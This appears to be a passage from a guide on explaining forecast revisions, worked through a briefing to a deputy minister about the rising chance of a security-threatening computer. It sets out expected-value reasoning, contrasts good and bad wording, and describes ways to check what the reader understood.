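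The paragraph on what has stayed the same serves the purpose intended for the footnote in the Iran estimate. It is short because it covers only the few unchanged things that could mislead the deputy minister if he thought they had changed. For example, if the forecaster had started counting a less powerful computer as enough, the date could have moved earlier without any progress in the laboratories.

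The last paragraph forewarns the deputy minister, who can check that 35% and 55% average out to today's 45%. It should also lead a good adviser to ask whether to wait for the March results. Starting now costs $4 million and prevents an expected loss of $4.5 million (45% of $10 million), an average gain of $0.5 million. If the contractor's offer stayed open until March and the work could still finish in time, the ministry could wait and start only if the chance rose to 55%. Half the time it would gain $1.5 million, and otherwise it would spend nothing, an average gain of $0.75 million. Waiting would then be better, so the briefing should include the date the offer ends.

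The final sentence addresses the reversal the deputy minister is most likely to fear. By March, the ministry will have spent $2 million and will need another $2 million to finish. If the chance has fallen to 35% by then, finishing still prevents an expected loss of $3.5 million, so he can carry on, even though he would not have committed the full $4 million at 35%. If the forecaster leaves this out, a fall to 35% in March will look like proof that she misled him in the autumn.

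The weak point in the calculation is the assumption that the work will finish before the computer exists. If the work takes a year and the forecaster puts the chance of arrival within that year at 5%, the programme can prevent the loss in only 40% of cases and breaks even. Because the margin is so narrow, she should find out how long the work will take before she sends the briefing.

### The same news, badly explained

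> We have reviewed recent developments and updated our forecast. We now expect a machine that threatens current security standards around 2029, rather than 2034. We changed the forecast because of new data, improved methods and expert judgement. We have high confidence that arrival by the end of 2030 is still unlikely, but the field is changing rapidly and any forecast may be revised. We stand fully behind our April forecast, which reflected the best available science. Departments may wish to review their plans.

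The forecaster could defend almost every sentence of this. Suppose 2029 is now the single most likely year. In April the median was 2034, and 45% is at the very top of ODNI's band for "unlikely". But the deputy minister would think the date had moved by five years, when the median had moved by three. He would also read that the machine should arrive around 2029 and that it probably won't arrive by the end of 2030. Both can be true of one forecast, but a busy reader will think someone made a mistake, or will remember whichever sentence suits him.

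He can't tell whether "a machine that threatens current security standards" is the same machine as the one in the April forecast. The list of causes would fit any forecast revision, so he can't learn from it whether anything happened in the laboratories or what to watch for next. "High confidence" and "unlikely" appear in one sentence, which ODNI forbids because "high confidence" describes the evidence and "unlikely" describes the event. Many readers would take the combination to mean "very unlikely".

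Readers in the antibiotics experiment barely noticed caveats like the warning that all forecasts are subject to revision. The warning also resembles the control statement that seemed to lower the central bank's credibility. Standing "fully behind" the April forecast is close to the psychologist's denial of doubt, and it is odd in a text meant to replace that forecast. The last sentence leaves the deputy minister to work out for himself that one of his two programmes has become worth starting, and he may not do so before the offer on it ends in November.

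### Checking what the reader understood

The simplest check is to show a colleague only the first sentence before publication and ask for a newspaper headline. A colleague given the first clause of the Iran estimate would have written that Iran had stopped trying to build a bomb, and the council would have had time to rewrite the clause.

The day after the briefing goes out, someone, preferably not the forecaster, should ask the deputy minister what the forecast was in April, what it is now and why it changed. He may be too polite to tell the forecaster that the briefing was unclear. A good answer would be "30%, now 45%, because the prototypes did better than expected in June." If he answers differently, his answer will help show which part of the briefing failed.

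| What the reader says | What probably went wrong |
|---|---|
| "They've moved it to 2031" | The date pushed out the chance that matters for the decision |
| "It's almost certain now" | He remembered the direction and not the figure |
| "They got it wrong in April" | The reason didn't register, or he took new evidence for a mistake |
| "It's gone up, so we're doing both" | He missed the separate thresholds |

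It also helps to read what the decision-maker's staff write about the forecast, because most people will hear of it from them. The 2007 document included the footnote, but people repeated the first sentence without it. If an official's summary gives the 45% but omits the end-of-2030 deadline, the forecaster should put the deadline closer to the number next time.

The briefing worked if the deputy minister can give both figures and the reason for the change, even if he declines the supplier job. It failed if he approves the job because he thinks the computer already exists. Whether he starts the programme is a poor measure of the explanation, because he may have no money this year or may know that the contractor is unreliable.

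Much of the advice in this model rests on studies of people very unlike the decision-maker. Burgeno tested students, Gretton and colleagues used paid online workers, and McMahon and Rholes recruited from a similar pool. Altenmüller and colleagues relied mostly on students and other volunteers with degrees. Almost no experiments have tested senior decision-makers, who have staff to check the numbers, can call the forecaster, and may have staked their reputations on the old forecast. Treverton's study covers senior officials, but it is a single case, so nobody can know how they would have reacted to a different first sentence.

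A forecasting office could test which of two versions of a briefing its readers understand better. It could send one version to a random half of the officials on its list and the other to the rest, then ask them all for the old figure, the new figure and the reason for the change. If half of one group and four fifths of the other answered correctly, about 40 officials in each group would usually be enough to show that the difference wasn't due to chance. Few offices have 80 senior readers, but one that publishes every quarter could combine the results over a couple of years.
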